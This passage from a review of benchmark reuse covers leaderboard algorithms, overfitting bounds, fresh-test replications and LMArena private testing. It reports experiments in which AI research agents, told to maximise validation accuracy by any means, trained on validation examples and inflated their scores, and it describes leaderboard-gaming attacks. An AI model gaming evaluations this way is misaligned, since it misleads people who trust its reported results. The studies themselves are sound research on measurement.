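Blum and Hardt avoid that limit by giving up on accurate scores for every model. A leaderboard only has to show the best result so far, so their algorithm, the Ladder, reports a new score only when it beats the current best by more than a step size chosen by the organiser. With a step of one point and a current best of 70%, a model that scores 70.6% leaves the leaderboard at 70%. If the next model scores 71.3%, the leaderboard shows 71%, because the Ladder rounds the score to the nearest step.

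The guarantee rests on counting. Accuracy can't rise above 100%, so with a one-point step the leaderboard can change only about a hundred times, however many models people submit. Listing when it changed and to what value takes few bits, and those bits are all that competitors can learn about the test labels. Each possible history leads a given competitor to one particular next model, so the number of models that could ever arise is limited. Blum and Hardt apply the bound for fixed models to all of them at once. A smaller step gives a more precise leaderboard but allows more histories, and with the best compromise the error of the top score is at most of order

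(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

This bound is loose, but it hardly grows with the number of submissions. With 10,000 test examples, a well-chosen step and 95% confidence, it is about 16 points for 1,000 submissions and 17 points for 10,000. The majority vote would inflate ordinary published scores by about 10 points with 1,000 submissions and 29 points with 10,000.

The Ladder did much better than its guarantee when Blum and Hardt attacked it. They used a version that needs no step size and reports a new score only if it beats the old one by more than one standard error of the difference. With 4,000 yes-or-no labels, its error under attack was no larger than luck alone would be expected to produce among k random guessers. Each new record makes the next one harder to reach, so the attacker finds only about log k guessers worth including in the vote. They also reran a Kaggle contest on photo quality,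 with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder's ranking was nearly the same as Kaggle's, and the few changes in the top ten were not statistically significant.

Competitors can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts, because each account has its own record to beat. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test examples needed to keep the error fixed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. It still concludes that something like the Ladder is unavoidable.

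The table summarises the worst cases, leaving out constants and minor factors. The last column gives the number of test examples needed to keep the error below a fixed level.

| What researchers see | Error with n examples | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores, with all models fixed in advance | √(log k / n) | log k |
| Exact scores, with adaptive models | √(k/n) | k |
| Scores with added noise, with adaptive models | k^(1/4)/√n | √k |
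| Only clear improvements (the Ladder), with adaptive models | (log k / n)^(1/3) | log k |

### Why ordinary research may do far less damage

Most benchmarks publish exact scores, so the second row applies to them, but it describes someone who exploits the test set, on purpose or by accident. Blum and Hardt point out that researchers who ask only whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best are in effect running the Ladder themselves. They see the other scores but don't act on them. Other explanations concern the task and the models.

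A test set with many classes is harder to overfit through repeated submissions. On a two-class test, guesses that score below chance are as useful as guesses that score above it, because reversing them gives a score above chance. With 1,000 classes, learning that an answer is probably wrong leaves 999 others. Feldman and colleagues prove that with m classes, n test examples and no prior knowledge of the labels, k submissions can raise accuracy above random guessing by at most order √(k log n / (mn)), as long as k is small compared with n/m. Reaching a given gain therefore takes at least about m times as many submissions as on a two-class test.

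Real attackers have prior knowledge, which weakens the protection that comes from having many classes. Feldman and colleagues attacked ImageNet's 50,000 labelled images using the outputs of a model that was already right about 75% of the time. Their best attack mainly chose among the model's top few guesses for each image. If it considers only the top two, the task effectively has two classes. The attack still gained only about 3 points from 5,000 submissions, whereas a majority vote on 50,000 yes-or-no questions would gain 10. Two-class tasks such as RTE and CoLA don't have this protection.

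Models that make the same mistakes reveal less about the labels than independent guessers do. Mania and colleagues' fourfold gain applied only to fixed models, but they also proved a bound for adaptively chosen ones. If the models are similar enough, the worst-case error falls from about √(k/n) to about √(√k/n), the same improvement that added noise gives.

The condition covers every model that researchers might have submitted had the scores come out differently, so nobody can check it directly. Each of these models must match entries on a much shorter list of reference models, disagreeing with them on at most 1/(4√k) of examples. For k = 10,000 submissions, that means agreement on at least 99.75% of examples, and the exact requirement is stricter still. The 85% average agreement among ImageNet models is far from establishing this, so similarity is a plausible but unmeasured explanation in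 the adaptive case.

*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) uses the fact that a method described in b bits is one of at most 2^b possible methods. The bound for fixed models then gives an error of order √(b/n) on a test set of n examples, no matter how many models the field tried. A trained network has millions of parameters, but b can be much smaller, because other researchers can reproduce the network from a description of the training method.

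The length of the description depends on the reader. Arora and Zhang imagine an expert who knows everything discovered up to the day the test set was made and nothing discovered since. This expert understands "train with momentum 0.9" because that technique is older than ImageNet. Batch normalisation, a later technique for stabilising training, needs a full explanation because it may have become popular for doing well on ImageNet.

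They estimated that ResNet-152, a well-known image network, takes between 426 and 1,032 bits to describe. The estimate depends on how they counted English text and on whether the expert already knows AlexNet, which its developers may have designed without the 2012 test set. ResNet-152's top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label is not among its five best guesses, is 4.49% on the test images. The upper bound on its true error is 7.39% for the shortest description and 9.49% for the longest. These bounds rule out severe overfitting but can't confirm small gains, such as ResNet-152's measured lead of 0.8 points over DenseNet-264, because the two networks' bounds overlap.

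Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this explanation on AI agents, which researchers can start fresh with no memory. One agent searched for good models on a task, using scores on a validation set. Another summarized the winning method in at most 32 tokens (short words or parts of words). A fresh agent got only this summary and the training data. Across eight tasks, its model came within 5% of the original or beat it in 38 of 41 cases. With an empty summary, the fresh agent only matched the first agent's first attempt.

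They also ran the search with one-bit feedback, so the agent learned only whether each model had beaten the best so far. On all eight tasks, this agent did as well as or slightly better than one that saw full scores. One-bit feedback also gives a usable bound on the error. With 50 submissions, at most seven improvements and 5,000 validation examples, only about 14 million feedback histories could lead to the seventh record, so its score is within 4.7 points of its true value with 95% confidence. On the five classification tasks, the measured gaps between validation scores and scores on fresh data were between 0 and 1.9 points.

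The explanation would be uninformative if overfitted models also survived compression, so Bertran and colleagues deliberately induced overfitting. They gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise validation accuracy by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data. A new agent given a 128-token summary could not reproduce any of these 38 results, but it reproduced 58 of the other 64. This overfitting was blatant, and the agents often trained on the validation examples. The test is weaker evidence about subtle overfitting, where a method does slightly too well because people have tuned it to one dataset for years.

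The fresh agent also differs from Arora and Zhang's sleeping expert because it is a recent language model, whose background knowledge may include which methods did well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A 32-token summary can rely on that knowledge, so the real description may be longer than 32 tokens. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that the model memorised validation examples before the experiment began.

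Developers can also build such limits into an agent's feedback. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) describes a procedure for agents that modify themselves and check each change on the same benchmark. The procedure tells the agent only whether a change was accepted, and it divides its allowance for errors among all possible histories of earlier decisions.

### Many criteria

The Ladder's protection depends on a single ranking. Language-model leaderboards often give a score for each task, and users who care about different tasks will rank the models differently. Suppose three models are submitted in turn. The first has error rates of 10% and 90% on two tasks, the second 40% on both, and the third 90% and 10%. With equal weights, the second model beats the first, with an average error of 40% against 50%. For a user who cares only about the second task, the third model is the best.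 Each new model sets a record in some ranking, so a leaderboard that reports every record has to report all three.

Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that the number of models that can take the lead in this way, each by a fixed margin, can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. With a fixed number of criteria, tracking the best score under every weighting still takes only about log k test examples. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of log k, it takes on the order of √k, as many as reporting every score with noise, so the Ladder's advantage disappears. The same holds if the leaderboard names an approximately best model without giving scores.

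They then attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks, splitting each into a part that the attacker could reuse and a held-out part. The attacker picked two existing models that make different mistakes and built thousands of routers, programs that send each question to one of the two models at random. After scoring the routers, the attacker combined the promising ones by a majority vote on each question. This is the coin-flipping construction, except that each random choice is between two models instead of between yes and no.

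Allouah and Duchi compared two kinds of feedback. With single-score feedback, the attacker learned a router's average score only when it set a new record. With multi-task feedback, the attacker learned the router's score on every task, unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all tasks and better on one. They counted a false winner whenever the final router ranked first among the real models on the reused part but not on the held-out part. The table gives the share of 250 trials that produced a false winner, and the 90th percentile of the gap between the best published score and the best held-out score.

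| Benchmark | False winners, multi-task | False winners, single score | Score gap, multi-task | Score gap, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 93.2% | 56.0% | 6.4 points | 3.9 points |
| LiveBench | 88.4% | 76.0% | 10.5 points | 7.2 points |
| HELM Lite | 99.2% | 0.8% | 4.6 points | 2.0 points |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100% | 61.2% | 11.9 points | 3.5 points |
| Average | 95.2% | 48.5% | 8.4 points | 4.1 points |

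The final router did not come first on the held-out part in any trial, so every first place it won was false. Multi-task feedback helps the attacker because it reveals the scores of many more routers, and a vote among more routers with known scores inflates the final score further.

The attacker behind the 49% average for a single score learned of every new record, however small, so that result isn't a failure of the Ladder. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, the rate of false winners fell from 56.0% to 8.4% with a single score, but only from 93.2% to 66.8% with multi-task feedback. Larger margins reduce false winners further but also hide real improvements.

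The attacker submitted 32,768 routers on three of the benchmarks and 2,048 on LiveBench, all designed to exploit the feedback. Allouah and Duchi do not determine how often the same problem occurs in ordinary development. To find out, researchers would have to trace which task scores guided later models and check whether the gains persist on new examples.

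## What fresh test data show about years of reuse

The worst cases show how much repeated use of a test set could distort scores. To measure the actual distortion, researchers need examples that nobody has used to choose a model. Some have collected new examples using the original procedure, and others have used existing test data that developers couldn't see.

Most of the well-known studies date from 2018 to 2020 and cover image classifiers and Kaggle contests. They found that test set reuse inflated scores far less than the theory allows. Researchers have since reanalysed the image results and run similar checks on AI research agents and language models. The results for language models were less reassuring.

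### New images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two of the most heavily used image benchmarks, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They had started with CIFAR-10, the smaller of the two, in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), partly because its creators had documented how they chose the images and had drawn them from a larger collection called Tiny Images.

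For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new images from Tiny Images, and two of the researchers did the labelling that paid students had done for the original. For ImageNet, they went through these steps:

1. They searched the photo site Flickr for images of each of the 1,000 classes, keeping those that people had uploaded at about the same time as the originals.
2. They showed crowdworkers grids of 48 images and asked them to pick the ones that contained the class. At least ten people saw each image, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency.
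3. They mixed original ImageNet images into the grids to learn how often people picked those.
4. For each class, they sampled ten new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the originals, which gave 10,000 images in all.

Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, a loss that Recht and colleagues compare to five years of progress. The order of the models hardly changed. The best CIFAR-10 model stayed first, and the ImageNet leader fell to third, but it had been only 0.4 points ahead of the new leader.

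These drops are too large to be chance, because the new scores are accurate to about one point. Developers may have overfitted the old images through years of reuse, or the new images may differ from the old ones in some systematic way. A single model's drop is consistent with both explanations, so Recht and colleagues compared models from a decade of research. If reuse were the cause, later models should have lost the most, because their developers benefited from more tuning on the same images. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the old test came with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images.

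This argument is weak because a harder test can produce such slopes by itself. Recht and colleagues sketch a simple theory in which every image has a difficulty and every model has a skill. If difficulties follow a bell curve and the new images are harder by the same amount for every model, then all models should lose the same amount on the probit scale. This scale converts an accuracy to the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The last column below applies the conversion to their published accuracies.

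| Model | Old test | New test | Drop in points | Drop on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10: Shake-Shake network | 97.1% | 93.0% | 4.1 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10: VGG network | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10: random features (no deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |
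| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet: Fisher vectors (no deep network) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 0.32 |

On CIFAR-10, a single shift of about 0.45 accounts for accuracy drops as different as 2.9 and 12.5 points. Better models lost fewer points because they had fewer borderline images to get wrong, and this alone would give a slope above one. The steady shift is better evidence than the slope against overfitting from test set reuse, because overfitting that built up over the years would have made the shift grow.

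On ImageNet, the shift grows slightly, from about 0.32 for the two oldest methods to about 0.35 for the later ones. At 80% accuracy, that difference is roughly one percentage point. It could be mild overfitting, but it could equally be chance or a flaw in the simple theory.

Recht and colleagues also showed that accuracy can depend heavily on which images are chosen. They made two more ImageNet test sets from the same Flickr pool, one from images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7 and one from the most frequently selected images in each class. Average accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on the original test for the first set and 2.1 points higher for the second, compared with 11.8 points lower for the matched set. Two sets of correctly labelled photographs from one source can therefore give scores 14 points apart, which is about the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks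 they tested, excluding AlexNet and a few models built to match it.

The researchers tested other explanations for the drop in accuracy, for example by retuning the models' settings and training on part of the new data, but none accounted for it. People did about as well on the new CIFAR-10 images that were hardest for models as on the hardest old ones. This doesn't show whether overfitting caused the drop, because a model could fail on such images either from sensitivity to small differences or from having been fitted to the old set.

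The design can't detect overfitting that affects every model equally. If reuse had raised all the old scores by three points, the models' ranking and the slope would be the same. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and add that testing for it would probably require new images from exactly the same population as the old ones.

### Why the ImageNet scores fell

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the 11.7-point average drop on ImageNet to the step that matched selection frequencies. With only about ten people judging each image, some poor images get high ratings by luck. The Flickr pool contained more poor images than ImageNet, whose makers had already filtered theirs. A new image rated at 75% was therefore more likely to owe its rating to luck than an ImageNet image with the same rating.

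This is the selection bias of earlier sections, applied to test images instead of models. In a simplified version of the process, Engstrom and colleagues show that the new set becomes a mixture of properly matched images and unfiltered ones. With n judges per image, the unfiltered share is

(α + β) / (n + α + β)

where α and β describe the spread of quality in the Flickr pool. In their illustration both equal 2, so with ten judges the share is 4/14, or 29%. It shrinks with more judges but never reaches zero.

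They then had 40 people judge each of the new images and some of the original ones. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, although the first measurement had been slightly higher for the new ones. Reweighting the new images to match the original ones reduced the accuracy gap to 5.7 points. Correcting for the noise that remained with 40 judges reduced it to 4.6 points with one method and 3.6 (± 1.5) with another.

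The correction also changes the evidence about reuse, because the slope is no longer clearly above one. After the correction, each extra point on the old ImageNet test came with 1.01 points on the new one, give or take 0.09. That range includes a slope of 0.92, which would mean that about two of the 26 points of apparent progress between AlexNet and the best model came from reuse. The remaining 3.6-point accuracy gap between the two tests could include overfitting, but Engstrom and colleagues can't separate it from other differences between the images. For example, the original images had to satisfy the judges of two experiments years apart, while the new ones had to satisfy only the later judges.

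Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, offered a different explanation for the drop in accuracy on the new images. Many photographs show several objects, but the benchmark accepts only one label for each photograph. A model that answers "desk" for a picture of a desk and a lamp is marked wrong if the official label is "lamp". Using labels from earlier relabelling projects, the team found more than one valid label for about 16% of the original images and 48% of the new ones. They then rescored 315 models, counting any valid label as correct. The drop, which had been about 6 to 14 points, shrank to between 0 and 11, and for 78 models it was less than one point.

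The size of this effect depends on whether the two sets of extra labels are comparable, and different teams made them by different procedures. An earlier team that checked 1,000 images from each set found much closer rates, 30.0% and 34.4%. If the people who relabelled the new images accepted labels more readily, models had more chances to be right on that set, and some of the shrinkage is an artefact. In both reanalyses, though, the images and their labels explain a large part of the drop, which leaves less for reuse to explain.

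Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, looked for overfitting without collecting new images. They altered test images slightly to make the classifier err, for instance by shifting them a few pixels, and calculated the error rate on the altered images, with weights that correct for the alteration. If the model is independent of the test set, this estimate and the ordinary error rate should agree, apart from chance. If the developers fitted the model to the test images, the ordinary rate should be lower.

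The method detected overfitting to the training images of two well-known ImageNet networks, VGG16 and ResNet-50, with near certainty. It found none to the test images, but this doesn't rule out a small effect. A network fits its training images directly, while reuse passes on only a little information about the test images. The method could therefore easily detect overfitting to the training images and still miss an inflation of a point or less in test scores.

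### The lost MNIST digits

A cleaner test would use images that the original makers had set aside and never released, and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits from 1994, comes close to offering this. Its makers prepared 60,000 test images but distributed only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) worked out how the makers had cropped, resized and centred the digits, and rebuilt the missing images from the original archive of scans. They checked the reconstruction by matching rebuilt images to the published ones. A network made practically the same number of errors on the official test set and on its rebuilt version.

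| Method | Error on the official 10,000 | Error on the recovered 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Best model (three networks combined) | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Every method had a slightly higher error rate on the recovered digits, but the methods ranked in nearly the same order. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 swapped places, but they had differed by only four digits in 10,000 on the official test. The best settings for nearest neighbours and the support vector machine were the same on both tests. For the simple network, the best size changed from 700 hidden units to 1,100, but sizes from 300 to 1,100 performed about the same.

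Some of the increase probably has nothing to do with reuse. The nearest-neighbour method has one main setting, the number of neighbours, so its developers had little to overfit with, but its error still rose by 0.24 points. Yadav and Bottou also found that the official test set isn't a random sample of the full 60,000 test digits. Nearly half of it consists of consecutive, unusually neat digits written by only 48 Census Bureau employees. They controlled the data much more tightly than the ImageNet study did, but not completely.

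They attribute the stable ranking to researchers comparing models on the same digits. Suppose one model makes 200 errors on 10,000 digits and another makes 170, with 40 digits that only the first gets wrong and 10 that only the second does. The difference is significant even as one of 4,545 such comparisons. But after only 50 experiments, the first model's error rate is 2% ± 0.5%, a range that includes the second model's 1.7%. The calculation assumes that researchers planned all the comparisons in advance, so it explains why rankings should last longer than scores but doesn't guarantee that they survive adaptive reuse.

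### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle contests provide fresh test data without the need to recreate a dataset, because Kaggle splits each test set into a public part, whose scores competitors see throughout the contest, and a private part, which decides the winner. The split is usually random, so a model that scores higher on the public part than on the private part does so either by chance or because it overfitted the public part. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compares the two scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

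"A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning" most closely examines the 34 Kaggle contests scored by accuracy. In 33 of them, a line fitted to the public and private scores of all submissions lay close to the diagonal, where the two scores are equal. The average difference was within two percentage points in 29 contests, with about as many positive as negative differences.

In the other five, public scores were noticeably too high, and each had an unusual test set:

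- In a contest to recognise surfaces from a robot's sensors, the public and private parts were not random halves of the same data.
- One contest used brain recordings from only seven people, so its 4,000 or so examples carried much less information than their number suggests.
- The other three had a public part of 90 examples or a private part of 100 or 209.

Roelofs and colleagues don't count these as adaptive overfitting, partly because in several the gap was smaller among the best submissions. They suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set. Many language model benchmarks are far smaller, including SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems.

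The results were less clear among the top 10% of submissions. In a contest run by the insurer Allstate, the best public scores were about one point too high. A majority-vote attack using the same number of submissions, 24,532, on a test of 59,657 yes-or-no questions, the size of the contest's public test set, could have raised the score by about 20 points.

They calculated how often a random split would produce gaps as large as the ones they saw. In most of the largest contests, such gaps were more common than chance predicts. They were most common among the top submissions and least common among teams' first attempts, which is the pattern reuse would produce. But with test sets this large, a gap of a fraction of a point is enough to stand out from chance.

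Roelofs and colleagues compared scores rather than ranks because a crowded leaderboard reshuffles by chance even when nobody has overfitted. Their results therefore support the claim that scores held up, but don't show that the public winner usually won the private contest. Competitors also knew that private scores would decide the prize, which gave them a reason not to overfit to the public ones. Researchers who publish on a benchmark aren't judged on a private score, and they may use the benchmark for a decade, while a contest lasts for months.

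### New questions for language models

Developers may also have trained language models on the test questions. A lower score on a fresh test set could then come from this contamination, from reuse of the old test set, or from both, and the scores alone aren't enough to separate the two effects.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) describes a well-known early check on GSM8k, a popular set of school word problems. The researchers had people write more than a thousand new problems, called GSM1k, in the same style and of similar difficulty. One chart covers 25 models that scored between 40% and 70% on the old problems. All 25 scored lower on the new ones, by 1.0 to 10.1 points and by 5.8 on average.

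Part of that drop could be because the new questions were slightly harder. With over a thousand questions in each set, the difference between two scores near 50% has a standard error of about two points. Averaging over the models hardly reduces this error because they all answered the same questions.

Llama 2 70B fell from 53.8% on GSM8k to 51.6% on the new questions, while Xwin-Math-7B, a smaller model specialised in mathematics, fell from 52.9% to 42.8%. Harder questions don't easily explain why two models with similar GSM8k scores lost such different amounts. The researchers concluded that some families of models, such as Mistral and Phi, had overfitted GSM8k, while others showed little or no sign of overfitting.

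These models are now old, and GSM8k no longer distinguishes between the leading models. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) instead tested models on new competition problems as soon as each contest came out. It found strong signs that models had already seen the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American contest for school students. The top models still did well on another contest held after their release, so contamination had inflated their scores but did not account for all of their ability.

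New contests can't replace a new test set built by the original procedure, because their difficulty varies from year to year. They are also short. A year of the AIME has 30 problems, so the score of a model that solves half of them has a standard error of about nine percentage points. A test this short can show that a model has memorised an old contest, but not that one model is two points better than another.

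### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena, seems immune to reuse because it has no fixed questions. Users type any prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena converts the votes into ratings on a scale like the one used in chess.

Singh et al. (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could still gain from repeated testing. LMArena let developers test unreleased models privately and choose which results to publish. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. This is tuning on the test set, with live votes as the test data, and readers of the leaderboard couldn't see how many variants a developer had rejected.

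If a company submitted 27 equally good variants to the Arena and each got 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, each rating would have a standard error of about 6 points. Luck alone would then make the highest of the 27 ratings roughly 13 points too high on average. Much of this luck would cancel on a fixed benchmark because the variants answer the same questions, but little of it cancels in the Arena, where each variant faces different users with different prompts.

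Singh and colleagues also found that access to the votes was uneven. They estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. In one experiment, training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on similar prompts. That gain can be real for Arena users, but it is little evidence of improvement in other uses.

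LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors and misleading statements. It said that any developer could submit models for testing, and that a company is not treated unfairly because another submits more variants. It also said it made no sense to publish scores for models that the public can't use.

The reply addresses fairness between companies better than it addresses the bias in the score. Even if every company could test 27 variants, each published rating would be too high unless it came from votes cast after the company had chosen which variant to publish. If the earlier votes still count, the excess shrinks as new votes arrive. The harm to rankings depends on how many variants each company tried, which the leaderboard didn't show.

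### Research agents

AI agents can now quickly run hundreds of experiments against one validation set, so developers can simulate years of reuse. Bertran and colleagues (2026) did this on eight datasets and kept a holdout set that no agent saw. When agents received only a score for each model and a neutral instruction to try a range of approaches, validation and holdout results stayed close throughout the search on all eight datasets.

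A fresh agent given summaries of at most 32 tokens matched 38 of 41 results without any validation data, which is evidence that these gains came from general methods. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where the summaries omitted important details. In a language-modelling task, a 16-token summary still worked, but results collapsed at 8 tokens because the summary had no room for settings such as the batch size.

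But the test for a match was lenient. A fresh agent passed if its result was at most a relative 5% worse than the original, so it could match a 94% accurate classifier with one that scored 89.3%. On SST-2, a task of judging whether a film review is positive, fresh agents with an empty summary averaged 91.1%. The best model from the experiment with one-bit feedback scored 94.3%, so if the original agents did about as well, an agent that received no help would have passed. The same is true of Folktables, a task of predicting income from census data, where the empty-summary average was 79.2% and the best model scored 81.9%. The experiment therefore supports gains of many points but can't show that the last point or two was real.

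The deliberate overfitting experiment has the opposite limitation, because its conditions were extreme. When agents could read the validation examples and were told to maximise the score, 38 of 102 results looked more than 10% better than they were. The 10% is again relative, so a score of 66% would count if the true figure were 59%.

For five of the eight tasks, Bertran and colleagues also shrank the validation set. They cut CIFAR-10's from 5,000 images to 200, with random errors in a tenth of the labels, and ImageNet's from 25,000 to 500. Both changes increase the benefit of memorising. The 38 cases show that agents will train on validation data if they can and their instructions push them to, but not how often ordinary agents do so.

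Neither experiment ran long enough to reproduce what happens when researchers build on each other's published results for ten years. Both suggest that access to the labels matters more than the number of attempts. This fits the AIRA2 result, in which agents couldn't see the labels used to score them and kept improving for 72 hours.

### Which reported improvements hold up

The studies that scored the same models on old and new data let us check individual claims directly. The table gives the lead of one model over another, in percentage points, calculated from the published scores. A negative number means the order reversed.

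| Comparison | Lead on the old test | Lead on the fresh test |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 over AlexNet | 21.8 | 23.0 |
| CIFAR-10: PyramidNet over Shake-Shake | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet over NASNet | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| MNIST: VGG-11 over ResNet-18 | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| School arithmetic: Llama 2 70B over Xwin-Math-7B | 0.9 | 8.8 |
| School arithmetic: Xwin-Math-7B over Llama 3 8B | 3.0 | −1.4 |

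On fresh test data, large leads between image classifiers survived, while the smallest ones vanished or reversed. Luck on a finite test set would produce this pattern even without any reuse. The 22-point gap between AlexNet and ResNet-152 reflected real progress, but the 0.4-point gap between PNASNet and NASNet was too small to show which was better.

The arithmetic results are a reason not to extend this finding to language models. One model's three-point lead over another reversed because its old score was inflated much more. Reusing a test set preserves rankings when it inflates every score by about the same amount, as it may have on ImageNet. Contamination and private testing inflate scores unevenly, because their effects depend on what each company put in its training data and how many variants it tried.

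Absolute scores have the least support from fresh test data. ResNet-152 correctly classified 78% of images in one collection of 50,000 photographs, but only 67% of new photographs from the same website. Choosing the new photographs differently would have raised the second score. Most of the drop comes from the choice of images rather than overfitting, but either way the 78% score overstated the model's accuracy on the new photographs.

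Fresh test sets are also too small to confirm most of the improvements that papers now report. If two models disagree on 10% of the 10,000 new ImageNet images, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 0.3 points, so a half-point gain could be luck. At the same rate of disagreement on the 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images, the standard error is about 0.7 points, so even a one-point gain could be due to chance.
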